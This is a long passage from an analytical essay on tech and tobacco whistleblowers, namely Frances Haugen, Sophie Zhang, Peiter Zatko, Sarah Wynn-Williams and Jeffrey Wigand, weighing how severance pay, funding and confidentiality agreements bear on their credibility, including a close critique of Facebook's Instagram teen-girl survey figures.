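Haugen worked at Google and Pinterest before joining Facebook in 2019 to work on political misinformation. In December 2020, after the company dissolved her Civic Integrity team, she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. They later described what followed in a public conversation, which Hendrix (2022) transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*. She worried most about poor countries where Facebook was most people's only access to the internet and did little to keep them safe. She thought 10 or 20 million lives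 were at stake over 20 years.

Haugen stayed for about five more months. By then she had moved to Puerto Rico, partly for her health, and she learned that Facebook did not let staff live in an American territory. She had a month to move back or quit, and she chose to quit. She spent her last weeks searching company systems far outside her job, expecting every morning that someone would catch her. Horwitz said he never asked her to take anything, but he pushed her with questions about what mattered.

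Her departure date therefore had an ordinary explanation unrelated to vesting. Facebook did pay her for nearly two years, and Horwitz recalled people complaining that she had taken "blood money". But if she had resigned in protest in December, she would have left with very few documents to support her opinions.

That spring she contacted Whistleblower Aid, a legal charity, which gave her the alias "Sean" (Mac and Kang, *Whistle-Blower Says Facebook 'Chooses Profits Over Safety'*, 2021). Its founder, John Tye, told her to go to the SEC. By October she had filed eight complaints there alleging that Facebook had misled investors (The Markup, *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower*, 2021). The law protected those complaints but did not clearly protect her for giving documents to a newspaper.

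The Journal began publishing on 13 September 2021. Haugen had at first wanted to stay anonymous, but her lawyers warned that Facebook would work out who she was as soon as reporters asked it for comment. She appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and before a Senate subcommittee two days later. She then offered redacted copies of the documents to 17 more American news organisations and a group in Europe.

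### Her money and her backers

Haugen said she had her own resources. "I did buy crypto at the right time," she told a New York Times columnist, whose article the Deccan Herald ran in India as *Inside the big Facebook leak*. She had moved to Puerto Rico, which exempts some residents from capital gains tax, partly to join "crypto friends." The column did not mention Facebook shares. After nearly two years on a normal pay package, she would have had some and could have sold them on the open market.

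Haugen's supporters could say that she was secure enough not to need anyone's money. But her own lawyer told The Markup that his charity had spent well over $250,000 on her case, on things she "couldn't afford". Both can be true, since many financially comfortable people can't pay for lawyers, security and a team to redact documents. Still, the help was substantial, and her opponents wanted to know who was funding it.

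Questions about Haugen's funding centred on Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, summarising a Politico report, said that he had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before and that his organisation Luminate was handling Haugen's press and government relations in Europe. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign*, Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who had co-founded The Intercept with Omidyar's backing, treated the funding as proof of a campaign to end free speech online. The Wall Street Journal's own editorial page pointed out that Bill Burton, a former aide to President Obama, was managing her publicity.

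Haugen answered that she had accepted money from Omidyar's groups only for travel and similar costs. The dates also support her. Omidyar gave the $150,000 before she approached the charity, and his groups started working with her in October 2021, long after she had copied the documents and after the Journal had published most of its series. Her account of the publicity does not sound like a well-rehearsed campaign either. She told Horwitz that she had media training only five days before filming *60 Minutes*, and that Whistleblower Aid was probably not a good fit for her.

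No donor in 2021 could have changed what Facebook's researchers wrote in 2019, but Omidyar's support could have affected how many people heard Haugen and which remedies they heard about. Luminate's *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight* called for regulation of social media's design and business model, which was close to what Haugen wanted. It is reasonable to treat her proposals as those of a campaigner with like-minded backers.

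Critics could also suggest that Haugen was motivated by a possible SEC award. The investor David Friedberg predicted on the podcast *All-In* that she might make billions, "more than any of us made at Facebook". SEC awards are capped at 30 per cent of the money recovered, so even a $1 billion award would have required the SEC to recover at least $3.3 billion. In 2019 Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million over misleading statements about the misuse of user data. A second penalty of that size would have brought her $10 million to $30 million, which is still a strong incentive. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks the podcast's forecasts, had found no public sign of any award by the end of November 2025.

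Haugen's complaints to the SEC are weak evidence of her motive, because filing them also gave her legal protection against retaliation. Her lawyer, John Tye, said she had hesitated to file because she did not want to be the company's adversary. A lawyer would be expected to say this about a client, but Haugen had been talking to a reporter for months before she called Tye, so the prospect of a whistleblower award probably did not give her the idea of coming forward.

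### Facebook's objections

During the Senate hearing, Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic from her work at Facebook". Afterwards the company added that she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody, and never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives.

Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Civic Integrity, replied that he had been there for over six years, managed many people and led many such meetings. MyJoyOnline quotes him as calling her ideas on regulating algorithms, opening up research and independent oversight "entirely valid for debate". His reply settles the point about seniority, though calling her ideas valid for debate does not mean he agreed with them.

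Facebook described Haugen's job accurately, and the description matters for anything she said from memory. She sometimes marked such claims herself. She told a UK parliamentary committee that about 60% of the content in Facebook's News Feed had come from groups, but added that she was recalling the figure and had no document for it. Her job hardly mattered for the Instagram research, since other people had done the work and she had copied the documents.

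### One in three teenage girls

The most disputed document was a set of 2019 slides on Instagram and its users' problems. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted one slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Twelve days later Facebook's head of research replied (Raychoudhury, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*), and the company then published two sets of slides with its own notes. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describes the survey. Researchers asked Instagram users in six countries whether they had had various bad experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Each person got six randomly chosen questions. If someone answered yes to any of them, researchers followed up on one of those experiences, asking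 whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no impact. Fewer than 150 teenage girls reached the follow-up on body image.

Raychoudhury gave these results for teenage girls, with the share answering "worse" on the first and last lines worked out by subtraction:

| Girls who reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body image issues | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
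| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

So "one in three" means at most about 49 girls, compared with 33 who said Instagram had helped. Even if 150 girls had answered and Facebook had picked them at random, which it hadn't, the true figure could easily have been between 25% and 40%. If equal numbers of girls really felt helped and harmed, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten.

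Facebook was also right that the figure covers only girls who already had body image problems. If half of all girls on Instagram had such problems, the figure would be one in six of all girls, not one in three. The Journal's article said that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues", but its headline did not, and many people repeated the number as if it applied to all girls.

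The company's case was even stronger on suicide. The Journal reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Those percentages came from 16 people out of 2,605. According to Facebook's notes on the second set of slides, the researchers had left out everyone who had problems but said none of them had begun on Instagram, which roughly doubled the estimates. On another slide, the researchers claimed that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression "unprompted". That claim was based on 40 young people recruited because they were struggling, and the discussion guide included questions about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

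Facebook said, correctly, that the survey's method could not establish what Instagram does to anyone's health, but it also said the results showed that Instagram "helps many teens". These claims conflict, because if a girl's own opinion is poor evidence that Instagram hurt her, it is equally poor evidence that it helped. And making one girl feel less lonely does not help another who feels worse about her body.

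Most outside researchers thought the slides did little to settle the question of harm. Candice Odgers, a psychologist quoted in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021), said that teenagers readily say social media harms them, but that her study of 2,100 young people found almost no link between social media use and measured distress. In a nationally representative survey by Vicky Rideout, 43% of respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were low, and 17% said it made them feel worse. NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its funders and that the reporter's husband had taken a job there. Readers can check the article's sample sizes against Facebook's notes, which give the same figures.

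Haugen went well beyond what the 2019 surveys can show when she told the Senate that the documents proved Facebook's "profit optimizing machine is generating self-harm and self-hate". Wells and colleagues mention larger surveys from 2021, which covered tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of their Instagram activity. Those would be a better basis for her argument than the widely quoted slide.

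### What the company knew and said

The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's managers had heard. For two years, the company's researchers had told them that Instagram seemed to make some girls feel worse about their bodies, and that social comparison was worse there than on rival apps. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps can be good for mental health. That August, two senators asked for the company's own studies, and Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of them. Executives may have sincerely thought the studies were weak, but they could have told the senators so.

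A former researcher gave the Journal one reason colleagues were slow to listen: "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." Money can affect whether people act on a warning as well as whether someone gives one.

Another set of records concerned Project Daisy, a test of hiding the number of "likes" on posts. Hiding them did not improve teenagers' well-being, but executives argued for launching the change anyway because the press and parents would approve. Instagram's head did admit publicly that it made little difference to how people felt. Academics have since gone back to the same files, which they can study whatever their opinion of Haugen. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) collects 70 recommendations from the company's studies of young users.

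### Who chose the records

Facebook confirmed that the slides were genuine when it published them with notes. After that, the argument was about sampling and wording, and readers could follow it even if they thought Haugen was greedy or partisan. Coxon's account, by contrast, is of private conversations at Anthropic, so people can only decide whether they believe him.

A genuine document can mislead if someone picked it from thousands that suggest the opposite. Facebook's researchers were looking for problems to fix, so they stressed the worst results in their slides. Haugen then searched for material that worried her, guided partly by a reporter's questions, and the Journal chose what to print. Each step probably made the resulting account more negative.

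Haugen tried to loosen her control over the story. She gave the Journal permission to publish the documents in full, which it declined to do, and then shared them with more newsrooms. Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021) describes enlisting academics to help release them more broadly. But only Facebook could supply the documents she had not copied. It released two sets of slides and, by the day of the hearing, had not told senators whether it would release more.

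The documents also give limited support to her remedies. She wanted platforms to show posts chronologically instead of ranking them by likely engagement. Internal research may show that ranking favours angry posts, but such posts also spread widely on Twitter and Instagram when both had chronological feeds.

### Later evidence

In November 2025 a court filing by American school districts described a 2020 Facebook study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company ended the project. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the method was flawed because the participants already believed that Facebook was bad for them. The experiment addresses part of the objection to the 2019 surveys because it changed what people did instead of just asking for their opinion. However, it tested Facebook use, so it provides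 little evidence about girls on Instagram.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and a Los Angeles jury found it liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram since childhood. Meta disputes both verdicts. The New Mexico verdict fits Haugen's complaint that the company's public statements didn't match what it knew. The Los Angeles verdict concerns one person's injury, so it can't support the claim that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

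Two former Meta researchers told the Senate in written answers that Haugen's disclosures led the company's lawyers to restrict its research. Sattizahn (2025) wrote that after 2021 the lawyers reviewed and edited nearly every research report he published there. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the findings. Meta replied that lawyers had long worked with its research teams and that this was not controversial. Savage (2025) answered that the lawyers were blocking some research and altering other research afterwards to obscure the findings.

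The two researchers are former employees with a grievance, but they say they have given Congress documents too. Horwitz told Haugen that staff had been complaining about growing secrecy before she took anything, so she can't be the only cause of it. If the researchers are right, though, the next person to leave Meta with a warning will find fewer candid slides to copy, and the public will have to rely more on that person's word.

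## Severance pay at Facebook and Twitter: Zhang, Zatko and Wynn-Williams

Facebook dismissed Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, eight months before Frances Haugen left the company with her documents. Zhang turned down severance because accepting it meant promising to stay silent. Twitter paid its dismissed security chief, Peiter Zatko, about $7 million, and within days he reported the company to the authorities. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director whom Facebook dismissed in 2017, signed a severance agreement but published a scathing memoir in 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has been pursuing her over the book ever since.

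### Zhang's refusal

Zhang's job was to find fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares from accounts that are not what they seem. In 2018 she found that most of the accounts liking posts by the president of Honduras were fake. Facebook allows each user only one personal account, but one person can run many pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures. Someone had set up hundreds of pages to look like the accounts of ordinary Hondurans. She later found a similar operation in Azerbaijan, where fake pages harassed the opposition and independent journalists.

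Facebook dismissed Zhang in September 2020, by her account for poor performance, after she had spent time on political cases outside her assigned work. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) recounts that she posted a 7,800-word memo on the company's internal forum on her last day. BuzzFeed News obtained the memo and published its main points. Fox Business' *Facebook whistleblower turned down $64G severance package* reports that she had refused $64,000 in severance that would have required her to stay silent. In April 2021 she told her story to The Guardian under her own name.

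The $64,000 is small beside the fortunes at Anthropic or WhatsApp, but its value doesn't depend on assumptions about share prices or vesting. Facebook offered Zhang the cash when she had just lost her salary, and she never received the money, whereas Kokotajlo eventually kept his units. Her refusal shows that she badly wanted to be free to speak, but not why, since someone furious at being dismissed might also give up $64,000 to be able to say so.

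Facebook's own announcements are better evidence for Zhang's account. In July 2019 it removed a network of accounts and pages in Honduras and linked some of them to people who managed the government's social media. In October 2020, a month after BuzzFeed's article, it removed thousands of pages that it tied to the youth wing of Azerbaijan's ruling party. She says she reported the Honduran network about eleven months before Facebook acted, and the Azerbaijani one more than a year before.

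Facebook replied that it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities and that it had taken down more than 100 manipulation networks around the world. The company therefore accepts that the manipulation happened, and the dispute is mostly about why it took so long to stop. Zhang thought Facebook neglected countries that brought it little bad publicity. The removals don't show whether she was right, because a company with too few investigators would also have been slow. But she had tried to persuade her managers before going public. An interview by Popovich (2021) takes its title from her own words, *I tried doing everything I could within the system*.

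### Zatko's settlement

Zatko, a famous hacker known as "Mudge", joined Twitter in November 2020. Earlier that year, according to Silicon UK, teenagers had broken into Twitter and posted from the accounts of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others. Twitter dismissed him in January 2022 and later cited ineffective leadership and poor performance. ChannelNews' *Twitter Paid $10M To Whistleblower Days Before Complaint* (the sum is in Australian dollars) reports that he had raised his concerns inside the company before he took them to the authorities.

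Zatko and Twitter argued for months over the pay he had lost. In June they settled for about $7 million, and he signed a nondisclosure agreement. It barred him from discussing his time at Twitter in public but let him talk to Congress and file whistleblower complaints, according to The Washington Times (2022). In July he complained to the SEC, the Justice Department and the FTC, alleging that Twitter had poor defences against hackers and had misled regulators about them. The complaint also went to lawmakers and leaked to the Washington Post in August, according to Gizmodo's *Twitter Reportedly Agreed to a Confidential $7 Million Settlement With Whistleblower*.

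By then Musk was in court trying to get out of his agreement to buy Twitter for $44 billion, claiming that the company had understated how many of its accounts were fake. Daily Maverick reports that his lawyer, Alex Spiro, told the judge on 6 September, "They're paying the guy $7-million and making sure he's quiet." Musk's side then argued that the payment was also a reason to cancel the purchase, because Twitter had not asked for his consent.

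Spiro's account suited his client, who wanted the court to think that Twitter had something to hide. But if Twitter was paying for Zatko's silence, it got little of it, since he could still tell the government and Congress everything he knew. Executives who lose unvested stock often fight for compensation, which explains the payment at least as well.

### Why a settlement cannot bar reports to regulators

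Two parties can settle what they owe each other, but they cannot agree to hide a possible fraud from the authorities, because its victims have not consented. SEC Rule 21F-17 applies this principle to securities law. It bans "any action to impede" people from reporting to the agency, including contracts that stop them from doing so and threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering contractor, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had stopped. It has also penalised companies that let former staff report to it but made them give up any award for doing so. So Zatko could keep his settlement, report Twitter, and still apply for a share of any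 penalty.

The SEC's rule covers only reports to the SEC. For his reports to the Justice Department and the FTC, Zatko could rely on the exceptions in his agreement and on courts' general reluctance to enforce contracts that conceal wrongdoing from the government, but none of these protections covers a memoir.

### The timing of Zatko's complaint

Twitter called the timing of Zatko's allegations "opportunistic". A critic could mean that he waited for his money, or that he was helping Musk.

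The first charge, that Zatko waited for the money, is probably true to some extent. Chronicle.lu, citing a source, says he filed his complaint soon after reaching the agreement. If he had filed in May, Twitter might well have broken off the talks. Someone who thinks a platform is a danger to national security arguably shouldn't wait for a cheque, even for a few weeks. But that is a criticism of his priorities, and the payment didn't change how secure Twitter's servers were.

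The dates mostly count against the second charge. Zatko had raised his security concerns by January, and Musk didn't reveal his stake in Twitter until April. Zatko filed his complaint two days before Musk tried to cancel the purchase in July, which looks suspicious, but his lawyer said that Zatko had begun preparing his disclosures before Musk's interest became public and that the two men had not been in contact.

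The part of the complaint about fake accounts is different because it answered statements Twitter's chief executive made in May, during the quarrel with Musk. It accused Twitter of lying to Musk, the allegation investors cared about most. S&P Global (2022) reported that Wall Street was reconsidering the odds of a settlement because of it. Fortune (2022) relayed a New Yorker report that at least six research firms had contacted Zatko's former associates, looking for information that could guide investors. Musk had agreed to pay $54.20 a share and Twitter was trading at around $42, so anyone who correctly guessed whether Zatko would stop the deal could make a lot of money.

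This was also one of his weaker allegations. Twitter had said that fake accounts made up less than 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to. Zatko objected mainly that Twitter had already excluded large numbers of accounts from this measure, so it was a poor guide to how many bots people would meet. He may well have been right, but the 5% figure could still have been accurate. The court never decided the point, because Musk gave in that October and bought the company at the original price.

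Other evidence makes Zatko's complaints about Twitter's security more plausible. New York's financial regulator had investigated the 2020 break-in and found that the company's controls were weak. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which suggests that Zatko's fear of foreign agents on the staff was reasonable. But both cases concern events before he joined, and they do little to establish his most serious charge, that Twitter had misled the FTC for years.

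### Wynn-Williams's severance agreement

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. In *Complaint*, her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she stayed despite serious misgivings partly because she would have lost unvested shares that were fundamental to her family's financial security. Sceptics usually have to guess at such a motive. She adds that she was seriously ill after giving birth and depended on the job for her health insurance and immigration status.

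Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017, and she lost 13,167 unvested stock units, worth about $2.2 million then and roughly $8 million by June 2026. Two weeks after her dismissal, she signed the severance agreement. Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

Wynn-Williams says that she signed her severance agreement under duress, because refusing would have cost her family its health cover and forfeited her right to reclaim $329,000 of her own money that she had spent on work expenses, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg. She also says that Facebook then refused to repay about $311,000 of it. If she is right, Facebook already owed her part of what it offered her for signing, as OpenAI did with its departing staff.

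The agreement barred her from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its products or its people. Facebook also promised not to disparage her. Any dispute would go to arbitration, where a private judge decides the case instead of a court and appeals are very limited.

### The order against promoting the book

Macmillan announced *Careless People* in March 2025, a few days before publication. Meta's lawyers first wrote to the publisher suggesting that the book might be defamatory. The next day Meta instead asked for emergency arbitration under the severance agreement. This made its case much easier, because a defamation claim would have required Meta to show that the book contained falsehoods, whereas a non-disparagement clause covers true criticism too.

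The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled for Meta on 12 March, finding that it would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He had no power over Macmillan, which had not signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and to retract her earlier criticisms where she could, "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". She had not attended the hearing, and says Meta sent the notice to a defunct email address. She challenged the order within a week, and Gowen upheld it on 31 March.

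The order made no reference to the claims in Wynn-Williams's book, as Macmillan said in a statement that Fortune (2025) quoted. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, was therefore wrong to say that the ruling "affirms" that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published".

In the arbitration, Meta also seeks $50,000 for each breach of the clause as liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance so that a company does not have to prove its losses. At that rate, 16 breaches would cost Wynn-Williams more than the whole $780,000. She says she has declined hundreds of invitations to speak about the book. If each appearance counted as one breach, accepting 100 invitations could have cost her $5 million.

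Meta has separately asked for $1,500 for each breach of Gowen's order. In April 2026 the arbitrator now handling the full case said that Wynn-Williams would probably break the order by appearing at an event where she knew the book would be on sale. The following month she sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, whose organisers had agreed not to sell the book. Meta still asked for sanctions, partly because the other panellists had criticised the company.

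American courts very rarely forbid speech before deciding whether it is unlawful. Wynn-Williams argues that an arbitrator, whose orders depend on courts for enforcement, should not be able to do so either. Meta answers that she agreed to arbitration and took the payment. People may sell their right to complain, and many lawsuits end that way. But Meta's position is harder to defend when it asks the arbitrator to punish her for silently attending a festival, something the severance agreement did not mention.

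### Her Senate testimony and Meta's account of her dismissal

On 9 April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified before a Senate subcommittee about Facebook's efforts to enter China. She accused the company of helping Beijing build censorship tools and of being ready to give it access to users' data. Meta called her testimony false and said it does not operate its services in China.

Nine days earlier, Gowen had suggested that she could not hold even informal talks with legislators, because they might repeat the book's claims in public. Meta declined to say whether it would seek sanctions over the testimony. Senator Grassley wrote to Zuckerberg that restrictive severance agreements "improperly silence whistleblowers", and compared Meta's agreements with those he had questioned at OpenAI.

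Meta says it dismissed Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior". Heidi Swartz, its senior employment lawyer, wrote that Wynn-Williams made her allegations only after it became clear that the company would no longer ignore her performance. Wynn-Williams says she received the highest performance rating available to her in February 2016 and her lowest a year later. Joel Kaplan, the manager she accuses of sexually harassing her, gave her the lower rating.

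Facebook investigated Kaplan and cleared him in July 2017. Both sides agree that Wynn-Williams had not handed over the evidence she was collecting. She says Swartz told her she could still submit it, and that the company dismissed her four weeks later while she was preparing it. Swartz says Wynn-Williams held it back to avoid an investigation into her own behaviour. The complaint reproduces emails in which Kaplan made sexual jokes to her, so part of her accusation doesn't depend on her memory. The emails can't show what happened in person, and Meta maintains that his conduct was "above reproach".

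Outsiders can't easily judge whether a dismissed critic was bad at the job, because a manager who resents complaints may give an employee poor reviews, and an employee who expects to be dismissed may start complaining. But Wynn-Williams's performance matters much less when judging her claims about China. Meta has acknowledged that it once explored offering its services there, and she could have seen the plans even if she was a difficult colleague.

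### Silence and severance

Stone also complained that Wynn-Williams had waited eight years to publish. Her delay was far longer than Zhang's or Zatko's.

| Critic | Dismissed | Money | Signed a promise of silence | First report to the authorities or named public criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang | September 2020 | Refused $64,000 | No | April 2021 |
| Zatko | January 2022 | Accepted about $7 million | Yes, with exceptions | July 2022 |
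| Wynn-Williams | August 2017 | Accepted $780,000, according to Meta | Yes | April 2024, to the SEC |

Wynn-Williams says the contract kept her quiet, and that Meta's own promises later persuaded her she could speak. In 2018 Facebook said it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 Meta told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct. She filed a 78-page report with the SEC in April 2024 and signed her publishing contract that December.

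Wynn-Williams's severance agreement is a good explanation for much of her delay, and she probably did not change her mind in 2025. Meta's promises were about harassment and working conditions, so they gave her little reason to think she could write freely about China. But the agreement can't explain all of the delay, because it could not lawfully have stopped her from going to the SEC in 2017. The non-disparagement clause was also still in her contract when she published, so she must also have become more willing to take the risk.

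Meta emphasizes money when it criticizes Wynn-Williams. In a statement quoted in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026), the company said that she had accepted "a large severance payment" and was using the legal process "to sell books". She does earn money from the book, which gives her a reason to make it dramatic. If the promise she made in return for the severance payment was valid, Meta can also fairly say that she took the money and then broke the promise.

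Wynn-Williams's decision to accept severance is almost no evidence that her claims are false. In August 2017 she had two young children, serious medical problems and no salary, so she would have needed the money whether her story was true or invented. The offer also doesn't show that Facebook knew it had something to hide, because companies routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Listeners can learn more about Zhang from her refusal than about Wynn-Williams from her signature, since many honest people in Wynn-Williams's position would have signed.

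### The position in late 2026

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026, asking it to lift the order and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. She argues, among other things, that American labour law forbids clauses like hers. That law doesn't protect supervisors, so she stresses in her complaint that she could not hire, dismiss or discipline anyone on her own judgement. This may surprise readers who took her for a powerful executive, though people can attend important meetings without having much authority. The judge heard arguments in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October.

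The order was still in force in early December, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. On 26 November Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London, and spoke about silencing without describing what she had seen at Facebook. Maitlis (2026) reports in *Emily Maitlis's diary* that Wynn-Williams told the audience she was scared and might end up "crushed and bankrupted". From January 2027 Britain will ban nondisclosure agreements that cover up harassment or discrimination. Maitlis points out that the ban leaves open what happens to an employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous technology.

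## Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco industry

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research until 1993 at Brown & Williamson, then America's third-largest tobacco company. He had signed a confidentiality agreement to keep his family's medical cover, and in the 1990s the company pursued him over the agreement, much as Meta has pursued Wynn-Williams. Wigand said publicly that the company had long known nicotine was addictive. By then a law firm clerk, Merrell Williams, had smuggled out thousands of pages of the company's papers, so people could check much of what Wigand said.

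### Four years at Brown & Williamson

Wigand, a biochemist, had worked in health care and biotechnology for nearly 20 years when he joined Brown & Williamson in January 1989. The company paid him more than $300,000 a year, and he hoped to develop a less harmful cigarette. He told his story on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 4 February 1996. *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (Lautenberg, 1996), a speech to the US Senate, includes the full transcript.

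Wigand says that scientists from the company's parent group discussed safer cigarettes at a meeting in his first year, and that a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, cut the discussion from the minutes. If the company called one cigarette safer, smokers' lawyers could argue that it knew the others were unsafe. Wigand says he complained to Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, who told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette. Wigand stayed in his job and, as he put it, "took the money".

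In late 1992 Wigand read new evidence that coumarin, a sweet flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco, caused cancer in animals. He says he wanted to remove it at once, but that Sandefur refused because sales would suffer. The company dismissed him on 24 March 1993, citing poor communication and performance. His appraisals had been good for three years and bad in the fourth. The bad appraisal could reflect his complaints or his temper. In the Vanity Fair profile *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Brenner (1996) describes him as prickly and prone to outbursts, so he may have been hard to work with even when he was right.

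Tobacco lawyers later asked Wigand under oath why he had not resigned. "Primarily the health care benefits for my daughter," he said, according to *'Insider' Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness*, a hostile West Virginia Record article. His daughter had spina bifida and needed expensive daily care.

### Severance and medical cover

Wigand's contract entitled him to severance pay and continued medical cover. Several months after dismissing him, Brown & Williamson sued him for discussing his severance package and stopped both the pay and the cover. It restored the cover, which paid for his child's treatment, only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. Few parents would risk a child's treatment for the freedom to speak, even if they were willing, like Kokotajlo, to risk their shares.

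The lawsuit may have been a mistake even from the company's point of view. Wigand told Brenner that he would probably have "gone away" and found another job if the company had left him alone.

Money delayed Wigand's public criticism. He told Lowell Bergman, a *60 Minutes* producer, that he could not talk about Brown & Williamson until his severance ended in March 1995. But in spring 1994, after notifying the company, he spoke to investigators from the Food and Drug Administration, which was looking into the tobacco industry, and he went on to advise the agency confidentially.

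By early 1995 Wigand was a schoolteacher earning $30,000 a year. He had taken the pay cut because Brown & Williamson had dismissed him and he had failed to find another corporate job, not so that he could speak out. He took his clearest risk that November, when he flew to Mississippi to testify in the state's lawsuit to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. His lawyer warned him that he could go to jail when he returned to Kentucky, where Brown & Williamson was suing him again. He hesitated for some hours before testifying.

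### CBS's money

Bergman had first approached Wigand for help with leaked papers from another tobacco company, Philip Morris. CBS paid him about $1,000 a day and $12,000 in all, roughly two weeks of his old salary. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, said the payment gave CBS "a vested interest in making this man credible". The objection is weak because Wigand did the work more than a year before he was willing to discuss his own former employer.

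CBS also agreed to cover Wigand's liability in Brown & Williamson's lawsuit. That promise could have been worth far more than the fee, and it gave the network a stake in his credibility. But CBS made it months after he recorded the interview in August 1995, and only after someone had leaked his name to the press, so it is unlikely to explain what he said.

CBS had its own financial reasons not to broadcast Wigand's interview. In September 1995 its general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for persuading Wigand to break his contract, a claim known as tortious interference. In November *60 Minutes* ran a version of the story without him. Westinghouse was about to buy CBS, and a large lawsuit could have threatened the sale. CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, also controlled the parent company of Lorillard, a tobacco firm run by his son, who had sworn to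 Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

Brenner reports that Tisch's company made nearly $1 billion from the sale of CBS and Kaden close to $5 million. Tisch denied any part in the decision, and Kaden believed she was protecting the network. Fear of a lawsuit alone could explain the decision, since Philip Morris had recently sued ABC for $10 billion. Either way, CBS held back Wigand's interview because of an agreement it had never signed. Macmillan, by contrast, went ahead with Wynn-Williams's book.

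The Wall Street Journal obtained Wigand's Mississippi testimony and published extracts on 26 January 1996. CBS broadcast the interview nine days later, when his main claims were already in print.

### The dossier

Brown & Williamson's lawyers had meanwhile hired a detective agency and John Scanlon, a well-connected publicist, to discredit Wigand. Time's *Tobacco Blues* describes two detectives visiting an old friend's home to ask for help with a "personality sketch". The agency produced a 500-page dossier with headings such as "Other Lies by Wigand" and "Mental Illness". Its accusations ranged from wife-beating and shoplifting to making a false claim for $95.20 of dry cleaning.

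The company's side gave the whole file to the Wall Street Journal, which checked it and reported on 1 February that many of the serious allegations rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence". It described some as "demonstrably untrue", including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Smith maintained that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

Some of the allegations had a basis. Wigand had been charged with shoplifting a bottle of liquor, though he said the charge was dismissed. His wife told Brenner that he had hit her during a quarrel in 1994, but he gave a different account of that night. An assault would be serious, but it would have no bearing on what Brown & Williamson knew about nicotine.

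The most relevant point in the dossier was that Wigand had earlier told a Justice Department lawyer, under oath, that a safe cigarette was impossible and that he knew of no fraud at Brown & Williamson. He later said that he had followed the advice of the company's legal department while he was still bound by his severance terms. If so, the severance agreement had affected his testimony as well as kept him from speaking publicly. A juror could reasonably have wanted other evidence before relying on his word.

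Wigand's finances later became more closely tied to the industry's opponents. According to the West Virginia Record, his anti-smoking foundation received about $2 million, partly from trial lawyers who had waived their fees, and his salary there rose from $30,000 to $125,000. Ron Motley, a lawyer who sued tobacco companies, lent him $505,000 to buy a flat, and Wigand testified that he had repaid only part of it. This money came years after his 1995 testimony, so it is poor evidence of why he first spoke, but it is a better reason for caution about what he said later in other smokers' lawsuits.

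### Merrell Williams and the company's papers

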